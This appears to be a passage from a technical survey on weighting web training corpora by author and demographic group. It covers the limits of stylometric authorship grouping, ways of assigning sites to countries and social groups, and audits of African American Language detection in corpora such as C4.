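Wang argues in a survey that no feature of style is independent of topic in all circumstances. The evidence includes an experiment with fan fiction, stories that borrow characters and settings from existing works. Researchers used the same authors in training and testing but swapped their settings, so each test story had a setting the classifier had never seen with that author. One classifier that used character trigrams fell from 100 to 44.6 per cent accuracy, and another fell from 98.9 to 67.4. The trigrams had included pieces of characters' names and other vocabulary from the settings.

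Function words are less sensitive to topic, but topic still affects them. In a study of two Greek journalists, four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. A change of genre can reduce accuracy more than a change of topic. In an experiment with 21 students, accuracy was 94 per cent when the topic was missing from the training data and 82 per cent when the genre was missing. For nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, classifiers trained on one and tested on the other did little better than chance.

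Forums pose the opposite problem, because many people write about the same subject. Wang describes a verification model trained on Reddit that scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data, but only 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. In the thread about the leaking tap, all three people write about taps and washers, so similar vocabulary is weak evidence of who wrote each post.

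These errors tend to merge strangers who write about the same topic and split up people who write about several. If developers balanced a corpus using these groups, a hundred bloggers who write about baking bread might share the weight of one author, while someone who writes about bread, tax and football might get the weight of three. The result would be closer to balancing by topic, which developers can already do more easily with a topic classifier.

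The evidence is mixed on whether hiding topical words helps models group texts by style rather than topic. In one study in Wang's survey, hiding proper nouns raised a character-based model's accuracy on new topics from 70.4 to 80.3 per cent. In another, hiding words by part of speech made an embedding model worse at retrieval across genres. Hiding a fixed list of words may remove some of an author's real preferences along with the topic. Choosing training pairs with different content, as Agarwal and colleagues did, avoids this loss because the network still receives every word.

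A writer's style also changes with age. In a German benchmark, a combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.90 for texts written within a year of each other to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. Someone who has blogged for decades may therefore be mistaken for several authors.

### Short texts

Huang and colleagues reported results separately by document length. The table shows the best score any model achieved in each length range. For verification, it gives the error rate at the setting where the model misses same-author pairs as often as it wrongly accepts different-author pairs.

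| Length of document | Right author in the top five | Verification error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 tokens | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 tokens | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 tokens | 54.3% | 4.8% |

Long documents are much easier to group by style, but many people never write one, and a typical Reddit account has only a few hundred words in total. Combining several texts by the same person helps, but the developer doesn't yet know which texts share an author. Web addresses and accounts can partly solve this problem. For example, a developer could combine all the posts from one apparently personal blog, compute a single embedding, and compare whole blogs instead of pages.

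### Other languages

The best retrieval scores in *AuthBench* ranged from 42.5 per cent for Chinese to 19.0 per cent for Russian. The mix of genres also differs between languages, so these scores do not measure the difficulty of the language alone.

Training on many languages can improve a model's results in languages with little labeled text. In *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025) trained one model on 4.5 million authors in 36 languages. It beat models trained on a single language in 21 of 22 non-English comparisons, and the gains were largest for languages with few authors, such as Kazakh and Georgian. All the non-English text came from Wikipedia's articles, user pages and discussion pages, so the model may do worse on blogs and online shops in those languages.

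Grouping texts by style will usually treat someone who writes in two languages as two authors. In two Greek experiments in Wang's survey, accuracy was 35 per cent within Greek but only 1 per cent when the program had to recognise the same writers in English machine translation. Other studies had more success with small groups of novelists. One found that a standard measure of style, applied to translated literature, usually identified the original author rather than the translator, which would suit a developer who wants to balance opinions.

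### AI-edited prose

Heavy AI editing removes much of the evidence of authorship. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), researchers had an AI assistant rewrite texts by known authors for clarity and professionalism, then tried to identify the authors with LUAR. Accuracy fell from 81.5 to 15 per cent on personal blogs and by 52.5 percentage points on emails from the energy company Enron. It did not fall on Reuters news articles, evidently because each journalist covers a fixed subject and LUAR had been identifying them by topic even before the rewriting.

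Lighter editing has a smaller effect. The survey reports that a prompt asking only for grammar corrections lowered a simpler classifier's score on blogs by 5 percentage points. Editing can also hide a writer's community. In a related experiment on identifying English learners' first language from their essays, accuracy was 88.9 per cent for the originals, 85.1 per cent after a person made minimal corrections, 64.9 per cent after a language model corrected the grammar freely, and 28.7 per cent after paraphrasing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found a similar loss when language models rewrote research abstracts.

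Posts rewritten by an AI assistant may look less like the writer's older work and more like other people's posts rewritten by the same assistant. Grouping by style could then split one author's posts or merge the posts of several authors. It is unclear how common either problem is on the web. Wang cites a benchmark of texts from 2004 to 2025 that showed no measurable shift in the AI era. But Visokay and colleagues found so much AI text on the web that a cautious developer would trust style more in older crawls.

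### The problem of scale

Even a very accurate verifier would fail on a large corpus if a developer applied it to every pair. Suppose ten million documents come from one million authors, with ten documents each. The number of pairs is

(10⁷ × (10⁷ − 1)) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹³

Ten documents make 45 pairs, so 4.5 × 10⁷ pairs share an author. That is about one pair in 1.1 million.

Suppose the verifier finds 70 per cent of the same-author pairs and wrongly links only one in 10,000 different-author pairs. It makes 31.5 million correct links and 5 billion wrong ones, so about 0.6 per cent of its links are correct. The average document is linked to six others by the same author and 1,000 by other authors.

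An error rate of one in 10,000 is a generous assumption. The best verifier in *AuthBench* had an error rate of 7.6 per cent when set so that its rates of false links and missed links were equal. At that setting, it would make 3.8 trillion wrong links here, and only about one link in 90,000 would be right. A real corpus can also be much larger. The documents that passed the filters for *Olmo 3* would make 7.5 × 10²⁰ pairs.

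Chaining makes wrong links worse because, as with matches between names, one false link can merge two whole groups. When links fall at random, a giant group starts to form once each author has more than about one wrong link on average. In this example, each author has about 10,000, so nearly all the documents would end up in one group and the result would be the same as ordinary token weighting.

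Two main methods reduce the number of wrong links. A stricter threshold accepts only the most similar pairs, and blocking compares documents only within smaller sets. The table uses a strict threshold assumed to find 30 per cent of same-author pairs and wrongly link one in a million different-author pairs. Each block has 1,000 documents and is assumed, optimistically, to contain all the work of every author in it.

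| Method | Right links | Wrong links | Share of links that are right | Wrong links per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, loose threshold | 31.5 million | 5 billion | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| All pairs, strict threshold | 13.5 million | 50 million | 21% | 100 |
| Blocks, loose threshold | 31.5 million | 0.5 million | 98% | 1 |
| Blocks, strict threshold | 13.5 million | 5,000 | 99.96% | 0.01 |

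Blocking with the loose threshold gives an excellent share of right links, but the average author still has one wrong link. If these fall at random, about 63 per cent of authors have their work grouped with someone else's. Adding the strict threshold reduces this to about 1 per cent. It also lowers recall, but this matters less than one might expect because chains of links can join documents that have no direct link. Documents have an average of 2.7 right links, so each will usually join most of its author's other work.

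Good blocks are hard to find. If each block is a website, style can separate the writers on that site but cannot link two blogs by the same person. If each block contains documents on one topic, it groups the different writers a verifier is most likely to confuse, which raises the false-link rate. Choosing candidates with a fast embedding search saves a great deal of computation but has the same drawback.

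The best blocks rely on evidence other than style, such as a shared name. Suppose again that one in ten pairs of posts signed "Anna Kowal" on different sites has the same author. With the error rate from *AuthBench*, a style match is about 12 times as common among same-author pairs as among others, so it raises the probability of shared authorship from 10 to 57 per cent. For two documents chosen at random from the corpus, the same match raises it only to about 0.001 per cent. The developer should not count a shared interest in baking as separate evidence, because the style score probably already reflects it.

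Letting a program decline to answer also makes its attributions more accurate. In one study of 10,000 blog authors in Wang's survey, a program that always answered was right 46 per cent of the time. When it answered only if the result was stable, its precision was 93.2 per cent and its recall 39.3 per cent. But balancing still requires a weight for each unattributed text, and counting each one as a separate author would split anyone who wrote several. It is safer to keep the grouping by site or account and change it only where the evidence from style is strong.

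### Who gets mistaken for whom

Wrong links may also affect some groups more than others. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied Reddit users who stated their native language, gender or year of birth in a label beside their username. They trained classifiers on about 5,000 words from each user and tested them on comments of at least 128 words, choosing among 4, 8 or 16 candidates.

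When the true author was among the candidates, accuracy did not depend on the mix of candidates, and no group's comments were misclassified significantly more often than another's. The researchers then removed the true author, so every answer was wrong. The classifier tended to choose people of the same gender, generation or native-language group as the true author, although the pattern was not significant in every comparison. When all the non-native speakers among the candidates had the same first language, the classifier was more likely to confuse them with each other than to confuse native speakers with each other.

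The second experiment is more like a web corpus, where most of the documents a program compares have different authors. It suggests that false merges will often join people from the same group. This could reduce a minority's total weight even if every text stays in the corpus. For example, a corpus might contain one text each from 900 native speakers of English and 100 people whose first language is Polish. The Polish speakers should have 10 per cent of the weight. If false merges leave 810 groups of native speakers but only 50 groups of Polish speakers, the Polish speakers' share falls to 5.8 per cent.

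The numbers in this example are invented, and the experiment does not show how large the effect would be among millions of authors. Wyss and Overdorf also needed users who had written a lot of English, and most of the non-native speakers reported high proficiency. People who write less, or less fluently, might be easier or harder to tell apart.

The same errors do less harm if the developer balances by group. Suppose the developer fixes the total weight for Polish speakers in advance and uses style only to divide it among them. Mistaking two Polish speakers for one writer would then move weight from those two to other Polish speakers, but the total would stay the same. False links between groups would still cause errors, and Wyss and Overdorf found only that wrong guesses tended to stay within a group. The developer would also need other evidence of which texts were written by Polish speakers,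 because clustering by style produces unlabeled groups.

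## Assigning sites to places and social groups

A developer who wants to set the total weight given to Nigerian or rural writers needs evidence about who runs each site. The main sources of this evidence are the server's location, the domain ending, the site's description of itself, and outside registers such as school statistics. All of them assign whole sites to groups without distinguishing between writers on the same site.

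### Where the server is

Every website has an IP address, and databases list the country where each address is in use. Dodge and colleagues looked up 175,000 random URLs from C4 in this way and found that 51.3 per cent of the pages were on servers in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines all have tens of millions of English speakers, but India had only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1 per cent, Pakistan 0.06 per cent and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, or about 27 pages in the sample.

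These figures are based on where sites are hosted, so they may understate how much of C4 Nigerians wrote. A blogger in Lagos may rent space from a company whose data centre is in Virginia. Large sites also keep copies in several countries so that visitors can load the nearest one, and a lookup from the United States may find an American address for a Nigerian newspaper. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The errors inflate the counts for countries with many data centres, so they don't cancel out in a large corpus. Raising Nigeria's weight on this evidence would give enormous influence to the few sites hosted there.

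### Country-code domains

Many domain names end in a country code, such as .uk or .ng, which a program can read from the URL. In Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl, 42 per cent of URLs and 39 per cent of hosts had one. The share of pages with a domain ending that Common Crawl can link to a continent, nearly always a country code, rose from about 8 per cent in 2015 to 37 per cent in 2018 and 45 per cent in 2026. The web can hardly have changed that much between 2015 and 2018, so most of that increase probably came from a change in which pages the crawler chose. In a corpus that pools many years of crawls, an older page is therefore less likely to get a country label.

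Countries also differ in how much they use their codes. American sites mostly use .com or .org, and .us accounted for only 0.18 per cent of URLs in the March 2025 crawl. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, had 4.0 million URLs under .ee, while the United States had 4.9 million under .us. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) used country codes to locate web pages and warned of this problem, citing Estonia and the United States. It also left out codes that people mostly use for other purposes, including .ai, .tv and .io. The code .io belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory, which has no permanent population, but it is popular with software companies and had more URLs than .us.

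It is safer to treat .com as missing information about a site's country than to count every .com site as American, which would wrongly assign other countries' .com sites to the United States.

Even with perfect labels, a corpus would not represent groups in proportion to their population. *Mapping Languages* (2020) found that population, internet access and GDP per person together best predict the number of words per country. It suggests sampling fewer texts from over-represented countries when an application needs a corpus that matches the population.

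### What sites say about their creators

Many sites have a page that describes who runs them. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used these pages to study whose writing the standard filters remove from training data. The researchers searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English pages with URLs ending in "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They dropped sites with several such pages, because it was unclear which one described the site's main creator. They paired each remaining about page with a random page from the same site. The resulting dataset covers 10.3 million sites, counted by hostname.

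Lucy and colleagues first separated individuals from organisations. They treated "about-me" and "bio" pages as the work of individuals and "about-us" pages as the work of organisations. For pages with only "about" in the URL, they trained a classifier on 10,000 examples of each type. It uses the frequency of pronouns such as "I" and "we", the share of words that are people's names, and the number of different first names, but not the page's topic.

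The classifier scored a macro F1 of 89.2 out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall, and "macro" means that individuals and organisations count equally in the average. The test pages had clearer URLs than the plain "about" pages that need classifying, so the score may be lower on those. Small businesses whose page tells the founder's life story are especially hard to classify. In total, the researchers counted 7.7 million organisations and 2.6 million individuals.

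This distinction can help with balancing by testing the assumption that a web address corresponds to one author. Treating anna.example.com as one author is much more reasonable if its about page is written in the first person singular than if the page begins "We are a family bakery". The classifier needs only the about page, so a developer could apply it before choosing a unit for each site.

Lucy and colleagues also extracted social roles from individuals' pages, such as "designer" and "mother" in the sentence "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". Simple word matching would also pick up mentions of customers and colleagues, so they labelled about 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to find only the roles that people claim for themselves. The model had a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent. It found at least one role on 77.7 per cent of individuals'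 pages, with an average of 5.5 roles on those pages. Some of the results need interpretation, such as "baby", which appears as a role because people write things like "I'm an 80s baby".

Artists, directors, designers and photographers are among the most common roles, as one would expect of people who need a website to find work. The sample therefore represents the population poorly.

### Finding a country in the text

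Lucy and colleagues used geoparsing, which turns place names in a text into locations, to find each site's country. They used Mordecai3, a program that looks up each place name in a geographic database and uses the context to choose between the candidates. It should place "Alexandria, Virginia" in the United States, not Egypt. The researchers then gave each site the country that its about page mentioned most often.

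This method labelled 63.2 per cent of the sites, whereas using country-code domains would have labelled only 10.38 per cent. The gap would be smaller in a multilingual corpus. *AboutMe* includes only English pages, many of them from the United States, where country codes are rare.

The apparent geography of the web varies considerably with the method used, as the table shows for three countries. The shares come from different collections, and the crawl in the middle column includes all languages, so only the large differences are informative.

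| Country | Server location (C4 pages) | Country code (hosts, March 2025 crawl) | About page (*AboutMe* sites with a country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51.3% | 0.22% | 46% |
| India | 1.7% | 0.61% | 5.2% |
| Nigeria | 0.015% | 0.04% | 0.46% |

Nigeria's share is about 30 times as large when measured by self-description as when measured by server location. At least some of the Nigerian writing that seems to be missing from C4 is probably in the dataset but hosted on servers abroad.

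*AboutMe* gives two accuracy figures for its country labels, both from a sample of 200 about pages that the researchers checked by hand. According to the appendix, the higher figure, 91.0 per cent, measures how often the chosen country correctly matches some place on the page. The lower figure, 79.46 per cent, measures how often the site's creator comes from or lives in the country that the page mentions most. Suppose Anna Kowal's about page says that she lives in Leeds and learned to bake in Paris, Lyon and Bordeaux. The program would correctly find France on the page but would assign Anna's site to the wrong country.

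A developer who wants to group writers by country should therefore use the lower figure, 79.46 per cent. Multiplying it by the coverage of 63.2 per cent shows that about half of the sites in *AboutMe* have a correct country label. The sample is small enough that the 79.46 per cent could easily be off by five or six percentage points. The definition of a correct label is also generous. If Anna grew up in Kraków and lives in Leeds, either Poland or the United Kingdom would count, although a developer might care which. The checkers also agreed less often about whether a creator identified with a place than about which place the text meant.

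Overall accuracy can also hide serious errors for countries with few sites. *AboutMe* assigns about 3 million sites to the United States and 30,000 to Nigeria. If the program wrongly assigned 9,000 American sites to Nigeria, perhaps because they belong to charities that work there, the American total would barely change, but those sites would make up 30 per cent of the Nigerian group. Giving the Nigerian group more weight would then also give more weight to American charities. Travel sites pose a similar risk, because they are the most common type of site in the North African group and, as Lucy and colleagues note, may be written for outsiders.

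Newer studies of image datasets assign text to places more loosely, using the places that captions mention. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States had the largest share of identifiable places in four collections, from 13.55 per cent in DataComp1B to 21.18 per cent in RedCaps. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions over-represented the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and under-represented Africa and South America, while Japan was the most common country in Japanese captions. A British tourist's caption about Nairobi counts towards Kenya in such studies, so the places mentioned in captions are even weaker evidence of where the writer lives than an about page is.

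Some developers already train models with country labels. For *MAPLE* (2026), researchers trained models on news articles, some of which began with their URL, country and continent. The news corpus included these labels, so the researchers didn't have to infer them. Like other forms of metadata conditioning, this doesn't change the weight of each text.

### Whose pages the filters remove

Lucy and colleagues used their labels to test ten common filters for quality and language. The largest geographic differences came from programs that detect English. One of them, CLD2, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages did mix languages, but the programs also misclassified names of products, people and places as foreign text. Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

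The filters slightly favoured individuals over organisations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages and 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

A developer who measures group sizes only after filtering can't see these losses. Reweighting could restore Eastern Asia's total share, but the extra weight would go to the people whose English pages had passed the filters. Assigning groups before filtering is better, because the developer can then check how many sites each group loses.

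### Who has no about page

*AboutMe* allows a rough estimate of what share of English-language sites have an about page. The March 2025 crawl had about 46.7 million hosts, or 21 million English ones if 45 per cent were mainly in English. But *AboutMe* pools 24 crawls, and the number of different addresses grows as crawls are added, because each crawl is a partial sample of a changing web (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, 2026). If the pooled crawls had two to three times as many English hosts as a single crawl, the 10.3 million sites in *AboutMe* would be between 16 and 25 per cent of those hosts.

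The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed pages with names like "our-story" and dropped sites with several candidates. Most sites still probably have no about page. WMTips' *Standard Pages*, a 2026 survey of 3.3 million websites, implies that only about 42 per cent have even a contact page.

Many sites are too small. According to *Evolution of the Chilean Web* (2013), an average of 39 per cent of the Chilean sites crawled each year from 2000 to 2007 had only one page, or only one that the crawler reached. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of machine-generated websites, sampled 1.3 million sites from Common Crawl and found at least 15 pages with enough text on only 9 per cent of them. A one-page site may still describe its owner, but a search for "about" pages will miss it.

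Someone who blogs anonymously about an illness or a bad employer is unlikely to publish a biography on an about page. On forums, the about page usually describes the forum or its owner rather than the people who post there. Weighting groups by self-description therefore works best for people who want to be found, and a developer has to decide separately how much weight everyone else should get.

Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because people state these less often on about pages. The researchers would have had to infer them for many sites, with a greater risk of error, and they preferred to extract what people had written about themselves rather than impose labels. Their classifier for individuals counts common pronouns, and they warn that it may mishandle pages by non-binary people who use less common ones, such as "xe". Laws that restrict the processing of sensitive traits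 are another reason for caution.

### Matching sites to outside registers

For organisations, a developer can often use an existing register, such as one of newspapers, schools, charities or companies, instead of the about page. The main work is matching each entry to a web domain. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides domain statistics for 96 crawls and URL data for three training corpora, including C4. With these, a developer can check how much of a corpus a register would cover before processing any text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) used Cloudflare's list of domain categories to sort Common Crawl's sites by topic.

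Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched FineWeb and its multilingual version to State Media Monitor, a database that rates news outlets by how far a government controls them. The database lists outlets by name, so the researchers had a language model suggest web addresses and then checked each one by hand. Matching the resulting 1,183 addresses to the corpora yielded 118 million articles from 136 countries.

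State media made up well under 1 per cent of the English pages but 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. If a developer gave each language a fixed weight, a few governments would supply a large part of the training text in some languages. Repetition adds to their influence, because FineWeb keeps articles that repeat between crawls. Removing these repeats would cut the 118 million articles to 58 million.

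Registers also go out of date. Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year back to 2013. State Media Monitor had just changed its rating of the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. As a result, 58.3 per cent of the 15.7 million English pages from American state media count as controlled, but none would under the previous year's ratings. The study's main trend, a rise in the controlled share of English state media pages between 2013 and 2025, also appears under older ratings. The share rose from 39 to 93 per cent under the 2025 ratings and from 33 to 82 per cent under those of 2022. Matching each page to the rating from its own year would be better for weighting individual outlets.

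### School newspapers and local statistics

A register can also link a site to statistics about its surroundings. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) did this with American high school newspapers. A school, unlike most writers on the web, has a known address. They wanted to know whose writing would pass the quality filter that OpenAI had used for its language model GPT-3. The filter favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and popular web articles.

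The researchers collected articles from newspapers that used the same website template and found each school's ZIP code, the American postal code, with Google Maps. That gave them 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools. They then added three kinds of data:

- the number of pupils and type of school, from the National Center for Education Statistics
- home values and the share of adults with a degree in the ZIP code, from the Census
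- the rural share of the population and the 2016 presidential vote in the county, from the Census and an election database

The final steps removed 31 per cent of the schools, leaving 968 in the main analysis. Some of those removed had no match in the education database or no figure for the number of pupils. The researchers also dropped schools in ZIP codes where the median home was worth a million dollars or more, because the Census data did not distinguish values above that level.

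The copy of the filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher with a doubling of home values, or with a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. Together, the factors explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Because they tend to occur together, the gap between a rich suburb and a poor rural county can be much larger than any single effect.

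### A neighbourhood's average is not a pupil's income

The study measured schools and their surroundings, and Gururangan and colleagues state that they did not consider individual authors. A ZIP code can contain schools with very different resources, and each school has pupils from richer and poorer families. The researchers' summary nevertheless refers to "authors of wealthy, urban, and educated backgrounds", although data about schools in wealthy areas can't establish the backgrounds of individual writers.

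Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson illustrated it by comparing immigration and illiteracy in the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53, because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. But among individuals the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate.

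The same can happen with training weights. Suppose 70 per cent of the pupils in a poor ZIP code come from low-income families, but many of those pupils have jobs after school, so they make up only 40 per cent of the newspaper's writers. Labelling every writer as low-income would mislabel 60 per cent of them. If all the writers wrote the same amount and a developer doubled the newspaper's weight to help low-income writers, 60 per cent of the extra weight would go to pupils who are not from low-income families.

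Area statistics still suit questions about areas, such as whether a filter removes more text from rural schools. But to balance a corpus by family income, a developer would need to know each writer's circumstances. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics on a large scale would be invasive surveillance, and many of the writers in their study were children.

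## Detecting dialect and demographic traits from the text

The main tool researchers have used to look for African American Language (AAL) in web corpora also relies on neighbourhood statistics. AAL, also called African American English or African American Vernacular English, is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. In "He be driving", for example, "be" means that he drives habitually. As *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out, not all African Americans speak AAL, and not all its speakers are African American.

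Even a perfect AAL detector would therefore measure only how much of a corpus is in AAL, not the race of its writers. A developer would still need accounts or web addresses to determine how many people wrote that text.

### How the 2016 model learned from tweets

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, wanted to find AAL on Twitter without choosing keywords in advance. They could not rely on users' names, because many were obviously invented, so they used location. Their method has four steps:

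1. Collect tweets with a known location. From an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013, the researchers kept 59.2 million from 2.8 million users in the United States. To focus on casual conversation, they left out retweets, tweets with links, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers.
2. Add census figures. They matched each tweet to a block group, a census area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the shares of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian people there. They then averaged these shares over each user's tweets.
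3. Learn four vocabularies. A topic model learned how often each word occurs in language associated with each of the four groups. It started from the assumption that a user's mix of vocabularies resembles the mix of people in their neighbourhood, but allowed each tweet to differ.
4. Score each text. The score for a vocabulary is the estimated share of the text's words that come from it.

The model is called a mixed-membership model because one text can draw on several vocabularies. It repeatedly reassigns each word to a vocabulary k, with a probability proportional to

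P(word | k) × (n_k + α · π_k) / (n + α)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them currently belong to vocabulary k, and π_k is group k's share of the user's neighbourhood. The researchers set α to 10, so the neighbourhood counts as much as ten words of text, slightly more than the average tweet's length of about nine words.

Suppose a user's neighbourhood is 60 per cent Black, 30 per cent White, 5 per cent Hispanic and 5 per cent Asian. Besides the word being assigned, the user's tweet has nine words, three currently in the Black-aligned vocabulary and six in the White-aligned one. The second factor is then (3 + 6)/19 for the first vocabulary and (6 + 3)/19 for the second, so the neighbourhood and the other words offset each other. If the word being assigned is 20 times as common in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in any other, it has a 95 per cent probability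 of belonging there.

The model used census averages for users' neighbourhoods, not the race of individual users. Blodgett and colleagues call these averages a "rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. Users' final scores for the Black-aligned vocabulary correlated at about 0.8 with the Black share of their neighbourhoods, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the census figures were an input and a higher α would have raised the correlation. Scores for the "Asian" vocabulary correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share. This vocabulary included Spanish and other foreign words and was partly a catch-all category.

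The linguistic checks are better evidence. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, such as "talmbout" for "talking about", 30 were at least as common in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. Three grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be", were 9 to 14 times as frequent in tweets by users with high Black-aligned scores as in tweets by users with high White-aligned scores. However, the constructions were most frequent in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and less frequent above that. The researchers suggest that the highest-scoring tweets may have been too short to contain them.

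### From tweets to web pages

A web page has no census area, so the model can use only its words. For new tweets, Blodgett and colleagues replaced the neighbourhood shares with an equal starting share for each group. The model ignores word order, so it cannot recognise grammar directly. A high AAL score for a web page therefore means that many of its words resemble those tweeted from Black neighbourhoods in 2013.

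Dodge and colleagues applied the model to C4 and labelled each document with its highest-scoring category. They labelled 97.8 per cent of the documents as White-aligned English, 0.09 per cent as Hispanic-aligned and 0.07 per cent as AAL. Most of the rest fell into the leftover category.

C4's blocklist removes any page that contains a banned word. It removed 42 per cent of the documents labelled AAL and 32 per cent of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2 per cent of the White-aligned ones. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without hostility.

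These removal rates exclude text lost to the language filter, because C4's makers applied that filter to both versions of the corpus that Dodge and colleagues compared. In the Twitter study, a popular language detector classified 13.2 per cent of the tweets from high-scoring Black-aligned users as not English, compared with 7.6 per cent for White-aligned users. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 of the tweets that three detection methods had rejected and found only three that were clearly in another language. C4's makers used a different detector, so its error rates may differ, but they kept a page only if the detector assigned at least a 99 per cent probability that it was in English.

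### The 2025 audit

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the same model over 12 mostly English corpora. They scanned eight in full and took 250-gigabyte samples of the four largest.

| Share of documents labelled AAL | Corpora |
|---|---|
| 0.0009% | FineWeb-Edu |
| 0.007% | RedPajama |
| 0.01–0.03% | DCLM-Baseline, Olmo-mix, Dolmino-mix, FineWeb, OpenWebText |
| 0.07–0.08% | C4, The Pile |
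| 0.12% | Dolma, RefinedWeb |
| 0.18% | RedPajama-v2 |

The order roughly follows the amount of filtering, from the strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu to the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, from which developers make their own selections. Deas and colleagues conclude that AAL is underrepresented compared with the US population. About one in seven Americans is Black, so this is very probably right, although it is hard to say what share of AAL would be correct. Many Black Americans do not speak AAL, those who do may not write it online, and much of the English on the web comes from other countries.

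The researchers then checked the labels, which Dodge and colleagues had not done. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 texts from C4 with scores of at least 0.5. They judged whether each text seemed to have a human author and whether it had any features of AAL. Their agreement on the second question was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

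| AAL score | C4 documents | Share with AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

If the scores were well-calibrated probabilities, about 55 per cent of the texts in the first row and 95 per cent of those in the last would be AAL. The actual share falls as the score rises. The first and last rows have only about 100 judged texts each, so either share could be off by eight to ten points, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

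Raising the score threshold makes the AAL labels less accurate here, although it would normally reduce false positives. When the rows are weighted by their number of documents, about 42 per cent of the texts that score above 0.5 have AAL features. Above 0.8, the threshold that most earlier studies used, the share is 30 per cent and only about 1,000 documents remain. Most of the 280,604 documents in C4 with the AAL label score below 0.5, because a document gets the label whenever its AAL score is higher than its score for each of the other three categories. The annotators did not check any of the documents that score below 0.5.

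### Why the labels fail

Many of the high-scoring texts without AAL features are lists of search terms. Music download sites, for example, fill their pages with the names of rappers and songs to attract visitors from search engines. The people in the Twitter sample presumably mentioned these artists often, so the names count as evidence of AAL. A page of almost nothing but these names can score above 0.9, while an ordinary AAL sentence may score lower because it also has many words that all English speakers use.

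Song lyrics also complicate dialect detection. In C4, 12 per cent of the documents labelled AAL shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics, down from nearly 15 per cent before the blocklist was applied. Deas and colleagues consider these figures underestimates because their method misses altered spellings and songs outside the collection. However, some matches could be coincidences, since eight tokens may be only six words. Lyrics often contain AAL, but they are performances, and the same song may appear on dozens of sites. Giving more weight to pages of lyrics would mostly amplify a few successful artists.

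The annotators often doubted that a native speaker had written the texts with features of AAL, including 51 per cent of those in C4. About 70 per cent of the doubted texts did not seem to have a human author. The rest included forum posts with exaggerated slang and advertisements in which companies imitated AAL, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". The annotators also found texts in other varieties of English mislabelled as AAL, including a religious text in Hawaiian Creole.

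Only about a fifth of the documents that score above 0.5 (49 per cent of 42 per cent) both have AAL features and seem likely to come from a native speaker. The annotators could not know who wrote each text, so this figure estimates how the language appears to knowledgeable readers. Their agreement on whether the writer was a native speaker was 0.62. They hardly agreed on whether a text was appropriate for a language model to produce (0.19), and did not agree at all on whether it reinforced stereotypes (−0.02).

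These errors affect conclusions about filtering. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the documents that the model had labelled AAL, but many of those were probably lyrics or search terms, so the rate for everyday AAL could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAL than White-aligned text. They selected the AAL texts from RedPajama-v2 using a minimum score of 0.8, but only 30 per cent of the C4 texts in that range had AAL features. The filters may have correctly removed some texts without those features. In a second test with known sources, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of spoken AAL than lyrics or tweets.

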